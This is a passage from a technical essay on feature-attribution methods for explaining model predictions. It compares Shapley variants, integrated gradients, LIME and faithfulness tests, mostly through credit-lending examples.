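Listing an irrelevant feature twice reduces the credit for the only feature the model uses, but the interventional values would still be 0.5 for the postcode and 0 for every other feature.

A feature can get conditional credit without being an input to the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI to the features to be explained, it received conditional credit because it is correlated with the other features, and their importance fell.

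Some researchers want explanations to give this kind of credit. Kumar and colleagues link it to redlining, the practice of refusing services to certain neighborhoods, where location acts as a proxy. If we replace low income in the postcode example with membership of an ethnic group, the conditional value of 0.2 reveals a connection that the interventional value of 0 misses. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to look for such bias, but note that one could also just measure the correlations. Measuring the refusal rate for each group would be more direct, and would not suggest to an applicant that the model had used ethnicity as an input.

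### Does the purpose decide?

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose of the explanation. Interventional values are "true to the model" and suit people who want to know why a particular model gave its output, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit people who want to learn about the process that produced the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses this distinction to describe what it calls a continuing controversy.

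They compared the two versions for the first purpose on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by either the interventional or the conditional version. Then they set the features to their average values one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional one included features that had little or no effect on the model.

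This result was nearly certain in advance because the model was linear on the scale they measured, which makes a feature's interventional value exactly the change that results from setting it to its average. The experiment is still useful as an illustration because a refused applicant who wants to know which entries raised the score is asking about those changes. It does not show what applicants should do, since changing an entry is different from changing one's finances, as in Beckers's savings example.

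For the second purpose, they used measurements of gene activity from leukemia patients. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because it gave credit to genes that the model had left out but that were correlated with genes it used. This matters to a biologist choosing which genes to test next, because a dummy feature in the model may be the real cause.

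But an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated features, did about as well with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. The biologist can therefore choose a model that represents the data better and then explain that model faithfully.

Frye and colleagues provided more evidence that conditional values describe the data. They proved that if a model's predicted probabilities are perfect, its conditional values depend only on how well each set of features predicts the real outcome. They checked this with a model that predicts whether someone has taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as the use of other drugs. They trained 1,024 models, one for each subset of the features, and measured how much each feature improved accuracy on average. These averages agreed with the original model's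 conditional values.

Chen and colleagues are right that the two versions serve different purposes, but only one of those purposes is explaining the model. They themselves say that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. A conditional value of 0.2 for income correctly describes what we can infer from income about the model's output in this population, but it would be false as a description of the income entry's effect on that output.

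### Using a causal graph of the world

Heskes and colleagues accept that conditional values can credit the wrong features, but they think interventional values leave out too much. If a low income leads people to live in flagged postcodes, it contributes to their refusals indirectly. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, include such effects by applying the do-operator to the person instead of the entry in the model:

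v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Setting a person's income can now change where that person is likely to live. The result depends on why the two features are correlated, which we have to represent in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For the postcode model with 90 percent correlation, the four simplest graphs give these values:

| Why income and postcode are correlated | Postcode | Income |
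|---|---|---|
| Income affects postcode | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Postcode affects income | 0.5 | 0 |
| A third factor affects both | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In every row, the interventional values for postcode and income are 0.5 and 0, and the conditional values are 0.3 and 0.2. Income's causal Shapley value is nonzero only if changing a person's income would change their postcode. Heskes and colleagues also split each causal Shapley value into a direct and an indirect effect, and income's 0.2 is entirely indirect.

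Their main example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional values are similar for both days, with most of the credit going to temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The causal values also credit the season, so they differ between the two days. Heskes and colleagues argue that this is closer to how people explain events, since people compare what happened with what is normal in the circumstances. They had not tested this on users and called for studies to do so.

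An earlier proposal, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), uses causal knowledge to restrict the orders in which features can be added, so that causes always come before their effects. If income affects postcode, income gets 0.4 and postcode gets 0.1. Heskes and colleagues think this may suit a clear sequence of events, where people tend to blame the root cause. But adding a causal arrow can change the values even if the arrow represents no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is present. Each feature has a Shapley value of ¼ when the output is 1. Adding such an arrow from the first feature to the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and ½, respectively.

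A complete causal graph is rarely available. Heskes and colleagues need only a rough ordering of the features, plus a judgment about whether features at the same stage affect one another or share a cause. In the bicycle example, they placed the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. Credit data is harder to order because a low income can force someone to move to a cheaper area, and living there can limit the jobs available to them. Two lenders with the same model and the same data could choose different graphs and give the same applicant different reasons.

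Heskes and colleagues disagree with Janzing and colleagues mainly about what to intervene on. Janzing and colleagues change a value entered into the model, while Heskes and colleagues change something about the person. Changing the entered value addresses a complaint that income was wrongly recorded. If the complaint is that poverty led to the refusal, the relevant change is to the person's circumstances, and the answer includes the indirect effect.

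### cc-Shapley: explaining the outcome instead of the model

Martin and Haufe instead use a causal graph to trace the negative value for breakfast in their diabetes example to collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes. Here it is the glucose reading, which both breakfast and diabetes raise. The two causes are independent in the population but correlated among people with the same reading.

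Their method, cc-Shapley, keeps the weights of the Shapley formula but replaces the change in score with

E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

Xⱼ is the feature whose importance we want, and Y is the real outcome, such as having diabetes. We observe Xⱼ and set the other features in S. If someone set the glucose reading by hand, it would no longer carry information about its causes, so knowing about breakfast would not help predict diabetes. Breakfast therefore gets zero importance. Information about breakfast still makes the glucose reading more useful, but glucose gets the credit for this.

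Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features each. They measured how one feature's importance changed when they took a second feature into account. When the second feature acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's importance a lot, but setting it made almost no difference. In this experiment, an algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, which is possible for linear systems with certain kinds of noise.

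In another simulation, the features were glucose, average blood sugar and BMI, and a high BMI increased the risk of diabetes. With conventional Shapley values, a high BMI appeared to make diabetes less likely, because both blood measurements depend on BMI and on diabetes and so act as colliders. With cc-Shapley, a high BMI correctly counted toward diabetes.

They also used real measurements of eight proteins, predicting the level of one, PKA, from the others. On its own, a high level of the protein PKC was associated with slightly more PKA. Conventional Shapley values showed a mixed or negative relationship, while cc-Shapley values showed a slightly positive one. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because the graph came from earlier research and nobody knows the correct importance of each protein. The experiment shows that the two methods differ in the expected direction, but it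 does not show that the cc-Shapley values are accurate.

The method takes a lot of computation because it requires fitting two models for every feature in every context. It also needs a causal graph, which usually takes expert knowledge to build, and it assumes that no hidden factor affects several of the variables. It does not suit images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning.

For explaining a lender's decision, the larger limitation is that the formula contains Y and not f. If the lender replaced its model with a different one, the cc-Shapley values would stay the same. Martin and Haufe intend this, since they want to describe the process behind the data. They say the formula can also take a model's output in place of Y, but this does not make it a faithful attribution. When a third factor affects both income and postcode, applying it to the postcode model gives postcode 0.5 and income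 0.2. These values add up to 0.7, although there was only 0.5 to divide, and income gets credit for an output it does not affect.

The difference in purpose also explains why Martin and Haufe disagree with Heskes and colleagues. Martin and Haufe calculated causal Shapley values for the breakfast example and found that a large breakfast still counted as evidence against diabetes. They call this false, and it is false as a claim about diabetes. But Heskes and colleagues set out to explain the model's prediction, and a larger recorded breakfast does lower that prediction when the glucose reading is held fixed.

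### Which question each version answers

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Interventional | How did each value on the record move this model's output, compared with values from other people's records? |
| Conditional | How does learning each value change the output we should expect from this model? |
| Causal (Heskes and colleagues) | How would setting a characteristic of the person change this model's output, including through other characteristics? |
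| cc-Shapley | What does each feature reveal about the real outcome, once collider bias is removed? |

Only the interventional version guarantees that a dummy feature gets zero credit, so it is the natural choice for a refused applicant who wants to know which entries affected the decision. But a feature can get credit solely because of how the model treats records that nobody has, as income did when the model returned 2 for an impossible applicant.

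Asking users which version of the Shapley value they find helpful is unlikely to settle which one to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions, including interventional and conditional ones. They left out causal versions as too demanding for systems that must respond within milliseconds. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews using a model's score and sometimes an explanation. No version made their decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation, but the explanations consistently made them more confident.

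## What attribution methods can and cannot guarantee

Mathematical proofs offer another way to compare attribution methods. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to proofs because they could not think of an experiment that would separate the faults of an attribution method from the faults of the model and the side effects of altering its inputs. They proposed axioms, which are properties that every attribution method should have, and designed integrated gradients to satisfy them.

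### The axioms of integrated gradients

Four of the axioms matter most here:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Dummy: a feature whose value never changes the output gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two models with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the attributions are additive, meaning that they add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the reference.

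Integrated gradients guarantees all four properties because it adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the input. A dummy feature receives zero attribution because the model's slope with respect to it is zero everywhere. Implementation invariance holds because the slopes depend only on the model's outputs. Completeness holds because adding up the slopes recovers the whole change in the output. Sensitivity follows from completeness, since a feature that is the only difference between the input and the reference must receive the whole change.

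A simpler method would use only the slope at the input itself, called the gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues show that this violates sensitivity, using the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose x is the number of missed payments on an applicant's record. The score rises from 0 to 1 with the first missed payment and then stays at 1. For an applicant with two missed payments and a reference with none:

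Gradient at x = 2: 0

Integrated gradient: 2 × ½ = 1

The slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1. The gradient at 2 is 0, so it attributes nothing to the missed payments, although a clean record would have scored 0.

Two earlier methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit backward through a network's layers and use larger steps to avoid flat regions like this one. But Sundararajan and colleagues found that both methods can give different attributions for two networks with identical outputs.

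The axioms don't determine a single method, because a method can satisfy all four by adding up slopes along any path from the reference to the input, or by averaging over several paths. Among single-path methods, only integrated gradients always gives interchangeable features equal credit. The Shapley value, which averages over one path for each order in which features can be switched from their reference values to their input values, also satisfies the axioms. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

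The dummy axiom comes closest to requiring that an attribution give credit only to the causes of a prediction. However, it excludes only features that never affect any prediction, so a feature that matters for other applicants can get credit for a prediction it could not have changed. Sensitivity is the nearest to a requirement that every cause get credit, but it applies only when the input and the reference differ in a single feature, and a refused applicant usually differs from the reference in many. In the earlier example of two gene variants, integrated gradients gives both variants zero, as the Shapley value does, without breaking any of the axioms.

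Attributions can still help find faults in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and several atoms in one molecule got identical attributions despite having different neighbors. This led them to discover that the network did not fully combine its information about atoms with that about pairs of atoms.

### Small changes and large differences

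Potyka and colleagues define faithfulness by what happens when a feature changes, without using a reference. Qualitative faithfulness requires the output to move in the same direction as a feature with a positive attribution, and in the opposite direction to a feature with a negative one. Quantitative faithfulness requires the size of an attribution to reflect the feature's effect. They interpret this to mean that the attribution is proportional to the change in output when the feature changes.

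Many models can satisfy these conditions only near the input. Potyka and colleagues describe a detector for unusual measurements whose output grows with the square of x, the difference from a normal value. At x = −0.5, the output is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers the output to 0.50, but raising it to 1 increases the output to 0.73, so no single attribution sign is right for both changes. At x = 0, the output rises whether x increases or decreases, so neither a positive nor a negative attribution would be right, and a zero attribution would suggest that the detector ignores x.

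For classifiers with smooth outputs and continuous features, the gradient provably gives the strongest qualitative guarantee available. Any method whose attributions are proportional to changes in the output is provably either equivalent to the gradient or based on a worse approximation of the classifier. These results support using the gradient, which Sundararajan and colleagues reject.

No method can satisfy both groups in the missed payments example. Sensitivity requires a nonzero attribution for the applicant with two missed payments, but qualitative faithfulness rules this out because slightly changing the number of missed payments would leave the score at 1. The applicant could reasonably ask about either the difference from the score of someone with a clean record, which integrated gradients measures correctly, or the effect of a small change, which the gradient correctly gives as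 zero.

Neither the gradient nor integrated gradients works for boosted trees. Potyka and colleagues suggest LIME for such models. In their experiments, LIME sometimes gave unfaithful explanations, as did SHAP, but it was robust overall.

### What LIME's local agreement establishes

LIME makes altered copies of the input by changing simple features, such as whether each word is present or whether each number falls in the same range as in the original. It then fits a linear model to the outputs for these copies.

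LIME fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of an input. A close fit shows only that the linear model matches the classifier on those copies, so it does not establish Ribeiro and colleagues' claim that LIME can explain any classifier faithfully by approximating it near the input.

Suppose LIME explains the score of the applicant with two missed payments using copies of the applicant with one, two and three. All three score 1, so the linear model fits perfectly with a coefficient of 0. If LIME uses equally weighted copies with zero to four missed payments, the scores are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The coefficient is then 0.2, and the linear model wrongly predicts 0.8 for the applicant. Of the two linear models, only the one that fits worse shows that missed payments affect the score. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LIME cannot guarantee sensitivity, because its copies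 may all fall in a flat part of the function.

More is known about LIME on simple models. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that when the model is linear, LIME's average coefficients are proportional to the model's slopes. But changing one of LIME's settings can make an important feature disappear from the explanation, and for models in general the approximation error does not shrink to zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that LIME's default software for tabular data ignores features that a linear function does not use, but can produce misleading artifacts for models that divide the inputs into regions, as decision trees do. These results assume a very large number of perturbed copies of the input. With fewer copies, the coefficients also depend on which ones are randomly chosen, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies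 as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Inferring a model's behavior from its attributions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for a large class of methods, we cannot safely infer from a positive attribution that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a zero that the feature makes no difference. People often make both inferences. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

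The theorem covers additive methods with a further property, which Bilodeau and colleagues call linearity. When a model is a sum of one term per feature, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The reference, or some of the people who make up the reference group, must lie outside the range of values that the user is asking about.
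- The possible models must be flexible enough to follow any pattern of interest near the input and a different, piecewise linear pattern elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

Under these assumptions, any attribution is compatible with any model behavior near the input. Suppose an applicant has five credit cards and the reference applicant has none. Model A's score rises by 0.2 with each card. Model B's score rises by 0.5 with each of the first four cards and falls by 1 with each card after that.

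| Number of cards | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 5 (applicant) | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0 |

The five cards get an attribution of 1 from both models, but canceling one card would lower the applicant's risk score under model A and raise it under model B. A user who sees only the attribution cannot tell the models apart, so any fixed answer will be wrong for one of them. Choosing at random does not help, because a user who says "lower" with probability p is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that the guaranteed rates of correct answers for two such behaviors cannot add up to more than 1, the total that random guessing achieves.

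This is a worst-case result, and attributions might do better on trained models, so they also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and tested whether attributions could predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To check the predictions, they varied each feature by up to 10 percent of its range and ran the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

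The theorem shows that users cannot infer how a model behaves near an input from additive and linear attributions alone. This is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The attribution of 1 for the five cards still correctly describes how the applicant's score differs from the reference score. The theorem does not cover the gradient, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does reveal the effect of sufficiently small changes.

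Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the model repeatedly to find out. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5 percent can move the output by 1 percent. By their formula, five runs at random values would detect such an effect with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent, and would never report an effect that did not exist. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

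### Credit for features that could not have changed the prediction

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and others argue in a series of papers that Shapley values are misleading even when calculated exactly. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a feature relevant to a prediction if its value belongs to some minimal set of the input's values that guarantees the output, and irrelevant otherwise. Beckers uses the same condition for relevance to define a cause when the inputs do not affect one another.

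*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small two-feature example, adapted here to lending. An applicant with a guarantor gets a risk score of 1, with or without arrears. An applicant without a guarantor scores 1.5 with arrears and −0.5 without. The four possible records are equally common, so the average score is 0.75. For an applicant with both a guarantor and arrears, the guarantor alone is enough to fix the score at 1, so the arrears are irrelevant.

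If only the guarantor is known, the average score is 1, and if only the arrears are known, it is 1.25. The Shapley values are therefore:

Guarantor = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

Arrears = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The irrelevant feature gets all the credit. Correlation is not to blame, because the two features are independent and the interventional and conditional values are the same. The result comes from averaging over different people:

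| Person used for comparison | Guarantor | Arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor and arrears | 0 | 0 |
| Guarantor, no arrears | 0 | 0 |
| No guarantor, arrears | −0.5 | 0 |
| No guarantor, no arrears | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

The guarantor lowers the applicant's score compared with one person and raises it compared with another, and the two effects cancel. The arrears are given some attribution because they would have affected the score if the applicant had no guarantor.

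To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, treating every input as equally likely. Most functions had a problem on at least one input, but the more serious problems affected a much smaller share of the 1,048,544 function-input pairs.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Combinations affected |
|---|---|---|
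| An irrelevant feature gets credit | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

These rankings ignore the signs of the attributions. The frequencies may also differ for real lenders, whose models are not a random selection of functions. The lender in the earlier example refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, and anyone with arrears who wants a large loan. If all possible records are equally common, an applicant with a bankruptcy and arrears who wants a small loan gets Shapley values of about 0.42 for the bankruptcy, 0.04 for the arrears and −0.08 for the small loan. The last two are irrelevant and should get zero by Marques-Silva and Huang's standard, but the bankruptcy still has by far the largest value.

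*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features, there are functions in which irrelevant features outscore relevant ones. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model with continuous inputs and outputs that has the same failure, even though its output cannot change abruptly.

One reply to these results is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) objects that it is hard to see what the values could mean without misleading people. It quotes an influential early paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which said that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get zero. The reply is right that the 0.25 for arrears has a meaning, as an average over comparisons with other people. But the early paper claimed too much, because the dummy axiom guarantees zero only for features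 that never influence the model, and the arrears influence it for everyone without a guarantor.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the failures to the choice of v(S), the score when only the features in S are present. Létoffé and colleagues replace it with

v(S) = 1 if the values in S guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise

and leave the rest of the Shapley formula unchanged. The guarantor now gets 1 and the arrears get 0. With this definition, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The new values no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the score, or by how much. They also fail to separate the lender that refuses people with arrears or a bankruptcy from the lender that refuses only people with both, since each problem still gets ½ under either rule.

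Checking every possible input is too slow for complex models, so their software, nuSHAP, can check a sample of records instead. They compared its five highest-ranked features with SHAP's on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about irises to 0 on images of handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools is too strong for the iris data. The experiment also cannot show that nuSHAP's rankings are better, because it measures only how much the tools disagree.

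### Faithfulness as agreement with interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the attribution predicts how much each intervention changes the output, within a stated tolerance.
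- Validity: the model's training prepared it for inputs altered in this way.

We can check agreement on the lender's model introduced at the start, f(a, b) = 2a + b + ab, where a is a missed payment and b is heavy credit use. The applicant who has both problems scores 4. Removing the missed payment lowers the score by 3, removing the heavy credit use lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4. The predicted effect of removing both is the sum of the two attributions.

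| Attribution | Missed payment (actual fall 3) | Heavy credit use (actual fall 2) | Both (actual fall 4) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| LIME, with the earlier weights | 2.67 | 1.67 | 4.33 | 0.33 |
| Effect of removing each feature alone | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

No pair of numbers can predict all three results exactly, since 3 and 2 do not add up to 4. The largest error must be at least ⅓, and LIME happens to achieve this minimum with these weights. The Shapley values are exact only when both problems are removed, and the separate effects only when one is. Which attribution is most faithful therefore depends on which interventions count and whether faithfulness is judged by the largest error. The separate effects would best serve an applicant who can fix only one problem.

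Three numbers are enough if one covers the combination: 2 points for the missed payment, 1 for the heavy credit use and 1 for having both. Removing either problem also removes the point for having both, so the numbers exactly predict how the score changes when one or both are removed. A lender can give every applicant this kind of explanation if its model uses only single features and a few pairs, which is close to Rudin's proposal to use models that people can read. With hundreds of interacting features, the list would be too long to be useful.

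Validity addresses the problem of unrealistic inputs, which Madsen and colleagues also raise against SHAP. They hide parts of the input during training to teach the model what to do when information is missing. But an applicant whose income was recorded wrongly needs to know what the lender would have decided with the correct income, which may differ from its decision with the income hidden. Even an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar record is part of the model's real behavior. Validity is therefore best understood as a requirement added to agreement, one that limits which interventions are worth using.

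### Building a model around its explanations

Madsen and colleagues argue that researchers should build these conditions into training, because ordinary training gives a model no reason to support explanations. They demonstrate this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. It learned to fill in hidden tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so hiding a token is a familiar intervention. The attribution for a token is

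αᵢ = score with the token − score with the token hidden

where the score measures the model's support for a particular output.

This attribution agrees by definition with the effect of hiding one token at a time. It can still miss causes, as but-for dependence did in the example of the lender that refuses anyone with arrears or a bankruptcy. If a review calls a film "awful" and "dreadful", and either word alone is enough for the same negative score, both words get zero because hiding just one leaves the score unchanged.

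Steerling-8B also explains its outputs with concepts, which are recognizable topics or styles, such as sports or a formal tone. The researchers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to pass information through them just before the output. The score for an output is the sum of one contribution per concept, plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. The contributions therefore predict exactly how the score will change when someone adjusts a concept just before the output.

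This exactness does not extend to the concepts' names. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be correct, but the label would hide part of what it represents. They therefore also require that people can recognize what the variables represent and that the concepts account for a large enough share of the prediction. The concept contributions describe only the last step of the computation, so users still need the token attributions to find which parts of the text influenced the output.

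The main drawback could be weaker performance. Madsen and colleagues trained language models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the layer imposed a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unexplained remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models differed from Steerling-8B in other ways too, so the comparison of models with and without the layer is better evidence of its effect on performance. The results suggest that developers of large language models can have exact concept contributions without giving up much performance if they plan for them before training.

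Madsen and colleagues also argue that explanations of ordinary models are arbitrary, because training could have produced an equally accurate model with different explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, and two equally good models each rely more on a different one. A ranking that is faithful to each model and allows no ties must order the features differently for the two models, so it cannot also be stable. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to learn which feature matters in the world. It matters less to a refused applicant, because only one model made the decision, and a faithful explanation should describe that model even if retraining would have changed the reasons.

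## How faithfulness is tested

Proofs about an attribution method apply to every model, but a lender also needs to know how well an attribution describes its own model. Researchers usually test this by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the result with what the attribution implies. The tests differ in how the input is changed and what counts as success.

### Predicting changes in the score

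One measure, called infidelity, treats an attribution as a set of predictions. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced it. The tester alters the input at random, and I lists the amounts subtracted from each feature:

Infidelity = E[ (φ₁I₁ + … + φₙIₙ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

The sum of the φᵢIᵢ terms is the fall in score that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. E averages over the alterations. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means every prediction was exact.

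An attribution's infidelity depends on which alterations the tester makes. In the lender's model f(a, b) = 2a + b + ab, removing the missed payment lowers the applicant's score by 3, removing the heavy credit use lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4. The table gives the infidelity of three earlier attributions when the tester removes one problem at a time, always removes both, or makes all three removals equally often.

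| Attribution | One at a time | Both together | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing each feature alone (3, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Shapley values (2.5, 1.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| LIME (2.67, 1.67) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Each of the three attributions scores best in one column. The 2019 paper shows that many existing methods likewise minimize infidelity, each for a different choice of alterations. A low infidelity is therefore useful only if the reader cares about the alterations used to measure it. The first column is the relevant one for an applicant who can fix just one problem.

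A related measure, faithfulness correlation, replaces random, equal-sized sets of features with reference values. It then correlates the drop in the model's score for each set with the sum of that set's attributions. Adding 100 to every attribution leaves this correlation unchanged, because every sum rises by the same amount. A feature that the model ignores could therefore have an attribution of 100 in an explanation with a perfect correlation. The measure can support a claim about which features matter more, but not about how much each one contributes.

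### Removing the named features or keeping only those

A rationale names features without giving numbers, so it predicts no amounts. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer, proposed two measures for rationales as part of what it called an initial set. Let R be the named features and s the model's support for its original output, such as the probability of the class it predicted:

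Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model's support for its prediction should fall when the named features are removed, and low sufficiency, because that support should remain when only those features are kept. Researchers do not always use these terms this way. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses "sufficiency" for the test that removes the top-ranked words, so anyone comparing published scores has to check the formulas.

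Suppose an applicant has both arrears and a bankruptcy, but the refusal letter names only the arrears. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0.

| | Lender refuses for either problem (OR) | Lender refuses only for both (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with arrears alone | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 0 (perfect) | 1 (worst) |
| Output without arrears | 1 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0 (worst) | 1 (perfect) |

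The two measures give opposite results for the same letter. Both are correct, because sufficiency tests whether the arrears were enough for the refusal, while comprehensiveness tests whether clearing them would have reversed it.

A letter naming both problems would get perfect scores under either rule, but so would a letter naming every feature in the record, since neither measure penalizes irrelevant features. Fair comparisons therefore need rationales of equal length. ERASER scores an attribution by averaging the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words.

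Deletion and insertion curves extend the same idea to a complete ranking. *RISE* (2018) proposed both for images, partly to avoid relying on people, who cannot tell whether an explanation gives the true cause of a decision. For deletion, the tester removes pixels in order of importance and plots the probability of the predicted class. A good ranking makes the probability drop sharply, which leaves a small area under the curve. For insertion, the tester starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a larger area indicates a better ranking.

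The area depends on the model as well as the ranking. As the two problems are removed from the applicant's record, the OR lender's output goes 1, 1, 0 and the AND lender's goes 1, 0, 0. The averages are ⅔ and ⅓, so the AND lender's explanation looks better, even though the two problems are interchangeable and so no other order would improve either result. With insertion, where higher is better, the averages are the same but the OR lender's explanation looks better. These scores can therefore compare explanations of the same prediction, but not explanations of different models.

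Lyu and colleagues object that removal tests treat another explanation method, one based on removing features, as the correct answer. They also cite Zhou and Shah, who show that a search algorithm can find the rationales that score best on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. But if an explanation is about the model's behavior, the right standard is how the model responds when its input changes. The objection is still a good reason not to treat one kind of removal as the only standard. If a lender has decided that one of these measures captures what its applicants need to know, it might as well search for the rationale that scores best.

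### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing part of an input can produce an input unlike those the model was trained on, such as a photograph full of gray pixels. The model's output may then change because the picture is unlike the training data, whether or not the missing pixels mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and a standard network that classified 76.68 percent of the intact test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image with the average color, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. But new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to classify the images remained, but the original network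 could not use it.

Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10 to 90 percent of them, with the average color.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five times for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better attribution method.

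Hooker and colleagues tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three image collections. Integrated gradients, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. They also did no better than a filter that finds edges in a picture without using the network. Averaging 15 noisy copies of an attribution did not help. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

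The unfamiliar-input problem is less severe for many credit records, because changing "arrears" to "no arrears" usually produces a record that matches some other applicant's. When an altered input is unrealistic, the model's response to it may not show how the model would respond to a realistic one.

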